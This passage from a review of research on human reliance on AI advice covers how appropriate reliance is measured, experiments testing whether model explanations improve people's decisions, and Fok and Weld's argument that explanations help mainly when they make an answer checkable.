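| Disagreements in which people follow the AI | 35 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Best possible score at that rate (Rₘ) | 85 | 86 |
| Actual score (B) | 79 | 82 |
| Reliance loss | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.6 | 0.4 |

People with explanation A follow the AI too often. Even with perfect judgement, someone who followed it 35 times would have to accept five wrong answers, so their best possible score is 85. People with explanation B follow the AI slightly too rarely, but both of their losses are smaller. The two losses for explanation A add up to more than 1 because the actual score is below the baseline.

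Guo and colleagues measure loss in points scored, or more generally in payoff, because the reliance level alone can mislead. If the person and the AI were equally bad guessers, every reliance level would lead to the same poor score, so no one's reliance would be worse than anyone else's.

The framework is useful because the two losses call for different remedies. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people did follow the AI more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people to be more sceptical in general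 would therefore have gained them almost nothing, because they needed help seeing which of the AI's answers were wrong.

In another reanalysis, of Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, even the ideal decision maker did only slightly better than the AI alone, because people's own judgements added so little. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to showing complementary performance, whatever explanations people saw. Researchers could avoid this problem by calculating the benchmark before running a study.

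These results depend on estimating what an ideal decision maker could know. Every contract or review is different, so a researcher cannot observe how often the AI is right on the same case. One method treats each recorded outcome as if it had been knowable in advance, which makes the benchmark too high. Another estimates from groups of similar cases, which makes the benchmark too low. Guo and colleagues mainly used the high estimate and confirmed their conclusions with the low one. Their framework also applies only when people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it does not fit a house-price estimate that falls between the two.

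A more basic limit for research on explanations is that the framework does not count the effort of reading a case. Its ideal decision maker already takes in everything in the case without effort, so Guo and colleagues note that an explanation derived from the case and the AI's answer would not change what she does. A real office manager needs time to read a contract and may miss the clause on page 14, so an explanation that points her to it can help.

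### Three views and a mixed record

Researchers have not settled on how to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used what they call the traditional view, in which people should accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, whatever they first thought. Ten used the view of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a "dominance" view, proposed by Cabitza and colleagues, based on whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

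The views can classify the same decision differently. If the office manager works out a wrong date and keeps it because the assistant agrees, the traditional view calls that overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case. If she replaces a wrong date with the assistant's correct one, the traditional view calls it appropriate reliance and the dominance view calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Someone who read only the labels could think that researchers using different views had observed opposite behaviour.

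Raees and Papangelis also recorded how various influences affected appropriate reliance. They counted seven positive effects, five negative ones and six cases with no explicit effect. These counts aren't a success rate for explanations, because they cover other influences too. The positive influences include getting a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice. The negative ones include difficult tasks and a poor impression of the AI, neither of which is meant to improve reliance. Feature-based and example-based explanations are among the influences with no explicit effect. The counts also give small experiments as much weight as large ones and combine results from different measures.

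The evidence also covers a limited range of people and tasks. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Thirteen measured overreliance but only eight measured underreliance, so a study could report that an intervention made people more sceptical without checking how much correct advice they rejected. Most of the measures assume that people accept or reject a single answer. None of the formulas covers someone who accepts half of a chatbot's paragraph and rewrites the rest.

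### What asking for a first answer changes

To measure relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, researchers need to know what each person would have answered without the AI. This is mainly why participants in most experiments give a first answer before they see the advice. Only four of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used a concurrent design, in which people see the task and the advice together.

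Asking people for a first answer may also change how they use the AI's advice. People who have already worked through the question can compare the AI's answer with their own, while those who see the advice immediately may start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A researcher who asks for a first answer only to measure reliance may therefore improve it.

Guo and colleagues found signs of this in a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction from the start, and others made their own first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues instead compared each group with its own baseline and benchmark. People who had answered first had a lower reliance loss, meaning they followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal,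 but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making a prediction first seems to have corrected how much people relied on the AI without helping them see when it was wrong.

People often ask an AI so that they don't have to work out the answer themselves. If an experimenter makes the office manager calculate the notice date before she sees the assistant's, she may notice a discrepancy that she would otherwise have missed. Her relative self-reliance could then be much higher in the laboratory than in her office, where she might not have calculated a date herself.

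A concurrent design is closer to that situation, but it doesn't collect people's initial answers. Researchers can instead have a separate, randomly chosen group answer the same questions without the AI. Comparing the groups can show whether the advice and its explanation improve decisions on average, but not which people would have been right if the AI had not misled them.

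## Do explanations of how a model reached its answer improve decisions?

In several early experiments, people made better decisions with an AI that explained its answers than they did alone. That comparison cannot show whether the explanation helped, because people also received the AI's answer. In one study, five anaesthetists used records of past operations to judge which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. They did better with an AI system that explained its predictions than without it. But Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, point out that the study did not test how the anaesthetists did with the predictions alone.

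Researchers who want to know what an explanation adds need a comparison group that sees only the AI's answer. They also need to consider how good the AI is compared with the people it advises.

### When the AI is much better than the person

Suppose people can spot 51 per cent of fake hotel reviews, little better than guessing, and an AI gets 87 per cent right. If they copy the AI on a random half of the reviews and judge the rest themselves, they score 69 per cent. If an explanation leads them to copy it on a random three quarters, they score 78 per cent. The explanation seems to have helped, but people are no better at noticing the AI's mistakes and would have scored 87 per cent by copying every answer.

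If people and the AI each get 84 per cent of answers right, people who copy more of the AI's answers at random will still score 84 per cent on average. An explanation can then raise their score only by helping them choose which answers to accept.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight experiments in which people had help from an AI with explanations. In every one, the AI would have done better alone. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51 per cent alone and about 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87 per cent. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, looked more closely at the results of Lai and Tan's experiment and noticed that explanations had made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether or not they were right.

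### Experiments with a closer match

Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks, and chose questions on which the AI would be about as accurate as the people. In two tasks, participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI got 84 per cent of these right, while people in pilot studies got 87 per cent of the beer reviews and 85 per cent of the book reviews right. On the third task, a set of law-school admission questions, the AI scored 65 per cent and people 67. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed this experiment. For the reviews, participants earned a few cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they scored above 90 per cent, which they could not do by copying the AI.

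One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and some of them also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI. For the law-school questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for the answer. Some explanations covered only the AI's top answer, and others also covered the runner-up.

On all three tasks, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but none of the explanations improved accuracy significantly over showing the AI's answer and confidence. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlights supporting that answer.

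That small overall difference combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews that the AI misjudged, however, people who saw such explanations did about 5 per cent better. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this helped them notice the AI's errors and learn to rely on it less.

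Even the groups without explanations saw a confidence score, so explanations had to improve decisions more than the score alone did. Explanations might still help when a designer cannot show a reliable score. But the experiment suggests that designers should try the score first, since it is quicker to read than a paragraph or a page of highlights.

Zhang and colleagues tested confidence scores and explanations separately. Participants saw a person's age, occupation and other details from the 1994 US census and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw the AI's prediction and could switch to it. Nine participants saw nothing else, nine saw the AI's confidence, and nine saw a bar chart of how much each detail had influenced the AI's prediction.

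People who saw the confidence score switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was high. Those who saw the bar chart switched about equally often at every level of confidence, much like people who saw only the prediction. The difference in switching between the chart and confidence groups was statistically significant, but nine people are too few to rule out a useful effect of the chart.

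Neither kind of help made people's final answers significantly more accurate. Knowing when an AI is likely to be wrong helps only if the person can find a better answer. Here the AI got 75 per cent right, compared with about 65 per cent for people on their own, and it was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence, so people who rejected a doubtful prediction tended to replace it with a worse one.

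### A transparent model and its mistakes

Highlights and bar charts only partly explain a complicated model. A model simple enough to show in full might be more useful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the model's estimate. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same estimates for ordinary apartments.

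In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature model in full were the best at predicting its estimates. But they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it added the full amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see that amount on the screen had what they needed to spot the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people who couldn't see it. Their answers were also further from the selling price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

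A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave similar results. In the third, people priced all the apartments themselves before learning there was a model. Those who later saw how the model worked corrected its mistakes about as well as those who didn't.

In the fourth experiment, people again saw the model from the start and were worse at correcting it if they could see its workings. Some participants also saw a note in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this note, people corrected the model more, and the difference between those who could see its workings and those who could not was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers had probably distracted people from the apartment.

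### Fraud analysts

Participants recruited online may know too little about a task to make good use of an explanation. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), a study led by researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, therefore tested three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer that were hard for a deployed model to classify. They first saw only each payment's details, then also the model's fraud score, and finally an explanation listing the six features that had influenced the score most. Three common methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, generated the explanations.

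Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts but made it more realistic. About 15 per cent of the payments were fraudulent, compared with half in the first study, and the analysts could refer doubtful ones to a senior colleague. They also calculated how much of the possible revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. The new experiment included two kinds of sham explanation, one listing features chosen at random and the other listing irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

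| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, second study | Revenue lost, second study | Seconds per decision, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and real explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 80.9–83.2% | 9.7–11.6% | 57.7–67.3 |
| Details, score and random features | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
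| Details, score and irrelevant features | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first study, the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues described this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not.

In the second study, by contrast, explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly improving their accuracy or reducing the revenue lost. The analysts did about as well with sham explanations as with real ones. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because an analyst who approved every payment would be 85 per cent accurate and catch no fraud.

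The analysts thought the real explanations helped. They were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27 to 36 per cent with a real explanation. They also rated the information much lower when the explanation was a sham, so they could recognise a bad one. Even so, the real explanations did not improve their decisions.

With only three analysts, these results give little evidence of how much fraud analysts differ from one another. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice or fatigue may have influenced the comparison. Still, the second study is a rare test of working professionals on their usual task, and it measures what their mistakes would cost.

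### Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn the same feature scores into ordinary sentences and answer questions about them. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people check warnings of cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, reviewed 20 alerts and gave an answer before and after using the system. The AI was right about 14 of the alerts, and the researchers made its confidence a poor indicator of which 14.

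A third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. Another third could also explore its explanations on a dashboard of charts, and the rest could ask a chatbot about the same explanations.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 11% |
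| Final accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

People were more accurate with both kinds of explanation, but they could have improved just by agreeing with the AI more, since it scored 70 per cent on its own, well above the group that saw only its verdict. The fall in relative self-reliance is more worrying, because people who used the chatbot kept their own answer only about one time in nine when they had started with the right answer and the AI disagreed.

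These figures are rough because the AI made only six mistakes, and each person could show self-reliance only on those. The averages are more reliable than the reported significance tests, whose results look too strong for 57 people with such varied scores. Still, chatbot users showed less self-reliance than dashboard users even though both tools drew on the same explanations, which suggests that an explanation's presentation can matter as well as its content.

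*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern. People who saw explanations written by a language model relied on the AI more than people who saw only the AI's prediction, but much of the increase came on questions the AI had got wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers had not planned the breakdown by right and wrong answers as a main test.

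### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

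A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), estimates the shortfall at 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. *AutoAnalysis* uses AI agents to find studies and extract their results, so that the estimate can change as new experiments appear. The larger figure may partly reflect better AI systems, since people can lose more accuracy by overruling a stronger one. It does not show that people have become worse at using AI, because the two intervals overlap and the analyses cover different sets of studies.

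Both estimates concern AI assistance in general, so they show that complementary performance is uncommon, but not whether explanations make it more or less likely. In *Explain To Decide*, Rogha (2023) reviewed experiments on how explanations affect decisions made with an AI, and noted that researchers had studied these effects less than the models and explanation methods themselves.

### Why explanations might not help

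Faithful explanations do not by themselves ensure that people notice a model's errors. In the apartment experiments, seeing the exact amounts that the model added up made people less likely to correct its mistakes. The explanations in Bansal and colleagues' law-school task had the same effect, although they came from a researcher and had no connection with the model's reasoning. Some highlights may mislead people by giving them a false picture of the model, but that cannot explain the apartment results. Faithful explanations might still be better in other ways.

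Anchoring is another possible cause. Bansal and colleagues showed people the AI's answer before they had formed their own, and suspect that this made independent thought harder. The third apartment experiment supports this idea, because people set their own prices first and seeing the model's workings then did no harm. But people in the drone study also answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. Anchoring alone also cannot explain why an explanation makes matters worse, since people who see no explanation still see the AI's answer.

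People may instead treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever the explanation contains. This would fit the drone study, where people relied on themselves less with a fluent chatbot than with charts of the same information. It would also fit people's tendency to accept more wrong answers along with right ones. Sham explanations can help test this, but in the second fraud study neither real nor sham explanations improved the analysts' performance, so we can learn little about persuasion from the comparison.

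People may also rarely use explanations to check the AI. When Bansal and colleagues asked participants how they had used the AI, only 17 of the roughly 330 sampled participants who had seen explanations said they had used them to check its reasoning. A few more had used the highlights to read faster. Researchers have tried to counter this with cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think more carefully about the AI's advice. However, the fraud analysts took longer when they saw explanations and did no better, which suggests that spending more time on an explanation is not enough if it contains nothing useful.

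Most of these experiments cannot show whether people accept the chatbot's wrong answers because they trust it too much or because they are not paying attention. The fourth apartment experiment comes closest to separating these causes. It removed a step that might have anchored people on the model's estimate, but seeing the model's workings still made them worse at correcting that estimate. The warning about the unusual layout largely removed the difference. This suggests that attention was a cause in that task, but it does not show why people overlook errors in other tasks.

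### Cases where explanations did help

Some explanations have improved decisions, including Röber and colleagues' interval counterfactuals for house prices and the heat maps for circuit-board inspectors. The heat maps may have helped because an inspector can check the highlighted spot for a fault. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question the AI's decision when visual and written explanations conflicted. Two misleading explanations that agreed could be especially persuasive.

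These results make it hard to say whether explanations help in general. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports experiments that separated the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation, and likewise concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support.

An explanation of the whole model can also expose a fault that would be hard to see in a single answer. Bansal and colleagues describe a medical model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign that a patient was less likely to die of pneumonia. When doctors saw how the model used each feature, they suspected that this pattern was spurious. They could do so because the explanation was specific enough about asthma to compare with what they already knew.

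## Why might an explanation's value lie in making the answer checkable?

Most explanations give people less to work with than the doctors had when they questioned the pneumonia model. A list of the features that raised a payment's fraud score, for example, does not show whether the payment is fraudulent. Fok and Weld think this is why explanations of a model's reasoning rarely improve decisions. They think explanations help only when they let people check whether the answer is right.

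### Telling wrong answers from right ones

In the earlier example of 100 contract questions, the AI gets 80 right and people get 60 right on their own. To do better than the AI, a person has to reject its wrong answers more readily than its right ones. If she could spot all 20 of its mistakes, she would reach the ideal score of 90.

She can also gain by spotting only some of the mistakes, as long as she does not reject too many right answers. Suppose she rejects half of the AI's wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, and answers those questions herself. On average she gains five right answers and loses three, for a score of 82. If she rejects a fifth of the right answers instead, she loses six and scores 79, which is worse than copying the AI.

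An explanation can also help by making an answer quicker to check than to work out. If checking takes as long as solving, a person might as well work alone. Fok and Weld count decisions that take less effort, as well as more accurate ones, as complementary performance. Suppose a person has 100 AI answers, 20 of them wrong, and needs ten minutes to work out an answer but one minute to check one. She can check all 100 and redo the 20 wrong ones in 300 minutes, compared with 1,000 minutes for working alone.

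Fok and Weld admit that this may sound obvious. But they say that most researchers in explainable AI have instead worked on models that people can read or explanations that accurately describe a model's reasoning, and that these seldom let anyone verify an answer.

### Mazes and certificates

Their main example is a maze. The AI answers whether a path exists from the entrance to the exit, and highlights the path if it says there is one. A person can then check whether the highlighted path crosses a wall, instead of having to solve the maze herself or take the answer on trust. She accepts the sound paths and solves only the mazes the AI got wrong, so she can benefit even from an AI that is less accurate than she is.

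Fok and Weld compare the highlighted path to a certificate, which in the theory of computation is evidence that makes a "yes" answer quick to check. One example is the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 30 points has more than 200 trillion possible colourings, and the number triples with each extra point, but a person or computer can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once. The problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

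Mazes are not NP-complete, and a computer can solve even a large one in a moment. But the analogy holds for people, who search a maze slowly but follow a marked path quickly. The relevant comparison is how much harder a decision maker finds it to solve the problem than to check the answer.

Certificates also support "yes" answers but not necessarily "no" answers, and this limitation carries over to explanations. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, the person knows that this path fails, but another may exist. If the AI answers that there is no path, it has no path to show, although a designer could have it highlight an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit. The office manager would have the same difficulty if she asked whether she could end the contract early. The assistant could support a "yes" by quoting the relevant clause, but to check a "no" she would have to look through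 the whole document, because no single quotation can prove that the contract contains no such clause.

### Two pieces of highlighted text

Explanations of the same type can differ in whether they let people check an answer. Fok and Weld show this with two examples of highlighted text. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers Ulm and highlights a sentence from a biography that gives his birthplace. Anyone who trusts the source can check the answer by reading only that sentence.

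In the second example, the AI has to decide whether a film review is positive. The reviewer praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI labels the review positive. Highlighting the praise would make that label look reasonable, because the praise is real. A reader can discover the error only by reading to the end, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

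One highlighted sentence in a biography can show a reader where Einstein was born, but a reviewer's opinion depends on how all the sentences in the review fit together. Even in the Einstein example, the reader can only check that the answer matches the biography, which could be wrong.

### Degrees of checkability

Fok and Weld describe verification as a spectrum. Problems whose outcomes are unrelated to the available information are at one end, and problems like the maze are at the other. A partial explanation can also be useful. If the AI highlighted only 90 per cent of the path, the person would have just a short stretch left to solve.

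Fok and Weld also describe a maze in which a complete path should not help. The maze has three exits, and the task is to find the one with the shortest path from the start. The AI names an exit and draws a path to it. This shows that the exit can be reached, but not that the others are further away, so Fok and Weld predict no complementary performance. They predict that people would benefit if the AI drew the shortest path to each exit, because people could then compare the lengths. This prediction assumes that each path is the shortest to its exit. If the AI might have missed a shortcut, people would still have to search the maze.

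Feature-based explanations of real decisions can rarely confirm an answer. At best they reveal a bad mistake, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps enough. The AI may be plausible but wrong, as with the film review, so the explanation doesn't reveal the mistake. It may also be right for the wrong reason. If the assistant gives the office manager the correct notice date but quotes a clause about invoices, she may reject the date. Even if she doesn't, she still has to find the notice period herself, so the explanation saves her no time.

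Chance also limits verification. A judge can check a defendant's age and criminal record, but no explanation can let the judge verify whether the defendant will reoffend, because that depends partly on things that have not happened yet.

### Faithfulness against verifiability

On this account, a faithful explanation has no special advantage when someone is making a single decision. Fok and Weld point to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's argument that people often reach an answer by quick intuition and justify it afterwards by slower reasoning. The justification does not describe how they found the answer, but if it is sound, a listener can still use it to check the answer. The full list of weights in a large linear model faithfully describes its calculation, but nobody could use thousands of weights to check a single answer.

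The apartment experiments support this second point, since seeing exactly how the model calculated its prices did not help people correct its mistakes.

An unfaithful explanation still has to be accurate about the evidence, so the cancellation clause doesn't help the office manager if the assistant made it up. Fok and Weld also limit their claim to isolated decisions. They accept that faithful explanations may help repeat users learn what an AI can and cannot do.

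### Demonstrability in groups

Psychologists had asked a similar question about when a group member who has the right answer can persuade the rest. Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos proposed in 1980 that this depends on how demonstrable the answer is. They set four conditions, all of which the office manager and her assistant could meet. The group must share a system of language or mathematics, as the two do if both can read the contract and count months. The group must also have enough information to solve the problem, which the contract contains. Members who could not find the answer must know enough to recognise it, and the manager can recognise the right date once she sees the clause. The member with the answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it, which here means showing her the clause.

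Laughlin and Adamopoulos placed tasks on a continuum from intellective tasks, which have demonstrable answers, to judgmental ones, such as matters of taste. In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that a group could solve mathematical problems if just one member had the right answer. Fok and Weld see the AI as that member. They class mazes and factual questions as intellective, and predictions about reoffending or loan repayment as judgmental.

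However, according to *Group Problem Solving*, a University of Oregon lecture outline, groups generally need at least two correct members before they accept a right answer on an intellective task. One is enough for insight problems, whose solutions seem obvious once someone points them out. A person with one AI adviser has no second member to back it up, so the comparison with groups works best when the AI's answer is almost as obvious once pointed out. Group members can also question each other, whereas most explanations in AI experiments are fixed, and the person alone is responsible for the decision.

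### The 29 comparisons

To support their theory, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments, counting each task in a study separately. For each result, they judged whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and AI together outperformed either alone (complementary performance).

| Did the explanation enable verification? | Complementary performance | Ambiguous | No complementary performance |
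|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The five successes involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In the three ambiguous cases, people who saw explanations did better than people alone or the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's advice and confidence. Two of these ambiguous cases come from Bansal and colleagues' experiments on reviews and law-school questions.

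Five rows picked at random from the 29 would have about a 1 in 119,000 chance of being exactly the five successes, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Hindsight is a more serious concern, because Fok and Weld labelled the rows themselves, in a paper meant to explain results they already knew.

Some of the labels could easily have been different. In their table, Fok and Weld label logical arguments for law-school answers as not enabling verification, although a reader could seemingly check such arguments and logic puzzles are standard examples of intellective tasks. Of two studies of multiple-choice questions with long texts, they label the one by Parrish and colleagues as not enabling verification and the one by Bowman and colleagues as enabling it. Bowman's explanations were interactive, which may justify the difference, but a reader who knew only the tasks might not have predicted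 it. If the law-school and Parrish rows counted as checkable, the pattern would be weaker but still strong, with five of seven checkable explanations succeeding and none of the other 22.

The original experiments behind two of the successes also fit the label "complementary performance" less well than the table suggests. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), participants accepted or rejected an AI's answers to factual questions. Half of the answers were right. Participants could not give their own answers, so they could never have more right answers than the AI, and no group answered the questions unaided. The experiment tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had also removed questions where the AI was right but its explanation failed to justify the answer, which excluded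 many cases where the AI was right for the wrong reason.

The result still partly supports the theory. When people heard the answers spoken aloud, a sentence of evidence helped them more than a well-calibrated confidence score did, whereas the explanations in the three ambiguous cases did not help more than confidence scores. But González and colleagues also found that explanations could mislead people into accepting wrong answers.

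The maze result comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022). In the first experiment, people who saw highlighted paths were more accurate on the largest mazes than people who saw only the AI's advice, in an analysis the researchers describe as exploratory. This is good evidence that the explanation helped, but weaker evidence that people did better with the AI than they would have alone, because every participant had the AI's advice for the test mazes. In pilot studies, people solved 83.5 per cent of the mazes alone, while the AI was right 80 per cent of the time.

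The successful studies differ from the others in more than checkability. Of the 29 rows in the table, 18 cover feature-importance explanations, which never succeeded, and seven cover written rationales, which succeeded four times. The simpler theory that text about the answer helps more than feature scores do would fit the table almost as well. Some of the failures, such as those on hotel reviews, also came from experiments that left little room for complementary performance.

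### Intuition about the task

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation derived only from the model cannot, by itself, show someone where the model is wrong. The model's answer is already its best estimate, and an explanation computed from the same model adds no information about the truth. Someone with no knowledge of the task can therefore do no better than accept the answer.

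Chen, Feng and colleagues imagine an alien who cannot read human languages and has to sort articles by topic. If the AI highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the AI associates the word with sport. But it cannot tell whether the AI is right, as a human reader could because she knows what basketball is. The researchers call such knowledge "intuition". People can use it to judge whether the AI relied on relevant information and whether that information supports its answer.

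The researchers also asked 242 people to use a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People agreed with the AI 71 per cent of the time when these features were labelled only "A" and "B", compared with 54 per cent when they could see the real names. Those who thought education mattered more than age agreed with the same predictions 91 per cent of the time when the AI highlighted education and 84 per cent when it highlighted age. The researchers had invented the model and measured only agreement, so the experiment shows that intuition affects how people respond to an explanation, but not that intuition makes their decisions more accurate.

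The proof is compatible with the maze example. It concerns what a perfectly rational person could learn, and such a person would see the path through the maze without any highlighting. Real people need the highlighting because it saves them effort. A Wikipedia passage, by contrast, can add facts that were in neither the question nor the model. Fok and Weld agree that people need some knowledge to use either kind of explanation, since nobody can check a path without knowing that it may not cross a wall. Their disagreement is one of emphasis, because they doubt that people's intuitions expose many errors in practice when an explanation does not let them verify the answer.

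A small study suggests that intuition can sometimes do more. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to predict either a person's income or their profession. Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with an AI's help while thinking aloud. For half of the cases, they saw which features had influenced the AI. For the other half, they saw the two most similar cases from its training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

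| Average accuracy | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with feature-based explanations | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

These examples did not let participants verify the answer the way a path or a quotation would, because two people's incomes don't establish what a third person earns. But they did give participants reason to doubt the AI. In 23 decisions, the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. It was wrong about the new case all 23 times, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of them. The examples also helped people notice details they would otherwise have missed, such as an organisation that suggested someone was a teacher.

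Chen, Liao and colleagues treat their numbers as exploratory. Only 13 people did each task, and the improvement over working alone was statistically significant for professions but not quite for incomes. No group saw the AI's answer by itself or with a confidence score. This result would also be ambiguous by the standard Fok and Weld applied to the three ambiguous cases.

Fok and Weld cite the study as a case where an explanation revealed serious enough errors to be helpful. But if a warning that the AI is unreliable counts as partial verification, so does a confidence score, and so does Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system that highlighted punctuation marks whenever it was wrong. The theory would then be circular, because any explanation that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones would count as allowing verification. The theory can rule something out only if "verify" has a narrower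 meaning, such as being able to establish from the evidence shown that an answer is correct, with less effort than solving the problem would take.

### Deciding in advance what counts as checkable

Independent coding would be an easy way to test the narrower claim. People who did not know the results could read a description of each task and its explanation, then judge whether a participant could use the explanation to establish the answer. If they agreed, and the explanations they judged checkable were still the ones from the successful studies, hindsight would be a much less likely reason for the pattern in the table. If they could not agree about cases such as the law-school arguments, "checkable" would be too vague to explain why those arguments failed.

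Researchers could also measure checkability directly. They would have one group judge answers with the help of explanations and another solve the same problems alone, then compare the two groups' time and accuracy. They could use the difference to predict how much the explanations would improve decisions in a new group. Research on teams offers a precedent. *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) reports on a paper by Nate Meikle of the University of Kansas that covers both the theory of demonstrability and how to measure it.

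Neither method would remove the other differences between the tasks, so researchers would also need to vary the explanation within the same task. Testing Fok and Weld's two predictions about the maze with three exits would do this. Their theory would be in doubt if one path helped people as much as three, or if three accurate paths did not help.

An experiment with contracts could separate the effects of verification and intuition. Two groups would answer the same questions with the same AI, one seeing the clause that decides the answer and the other seeing only the words that most influenced the AI. Half of each group would first learn how notice periods work. Other groups would work alone or see only the AI's answer and its confidence. If only the clause improved decisions, that would support Fok and Weld. If trained people caught just as many errors from the influential words, just as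 quickly, then knowledge of the task would matter more than whether the explanation let them verify the answer.

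## How does the cost of checking change what people do?

A quoted clause can expose a mistake only if someone reads it. The office manager may have the clause on her screen and still put 31 October in her calendar, because she is busy and the assistant's dates are usually right.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is a choice. In their view, people weigh the effort of getting the right answer against what they gain from it, often unconsciously, and accept the AI's answer when the effort does not seem worthwhile. The idea comes from behavioural economics, where experiments have found that people put in more mental effort when the reward is larger. Other researchers had blamed overreliance on excessive trust or on cognitive biases such as anchoring, which makes it look like a fixed weakness in how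 people think.

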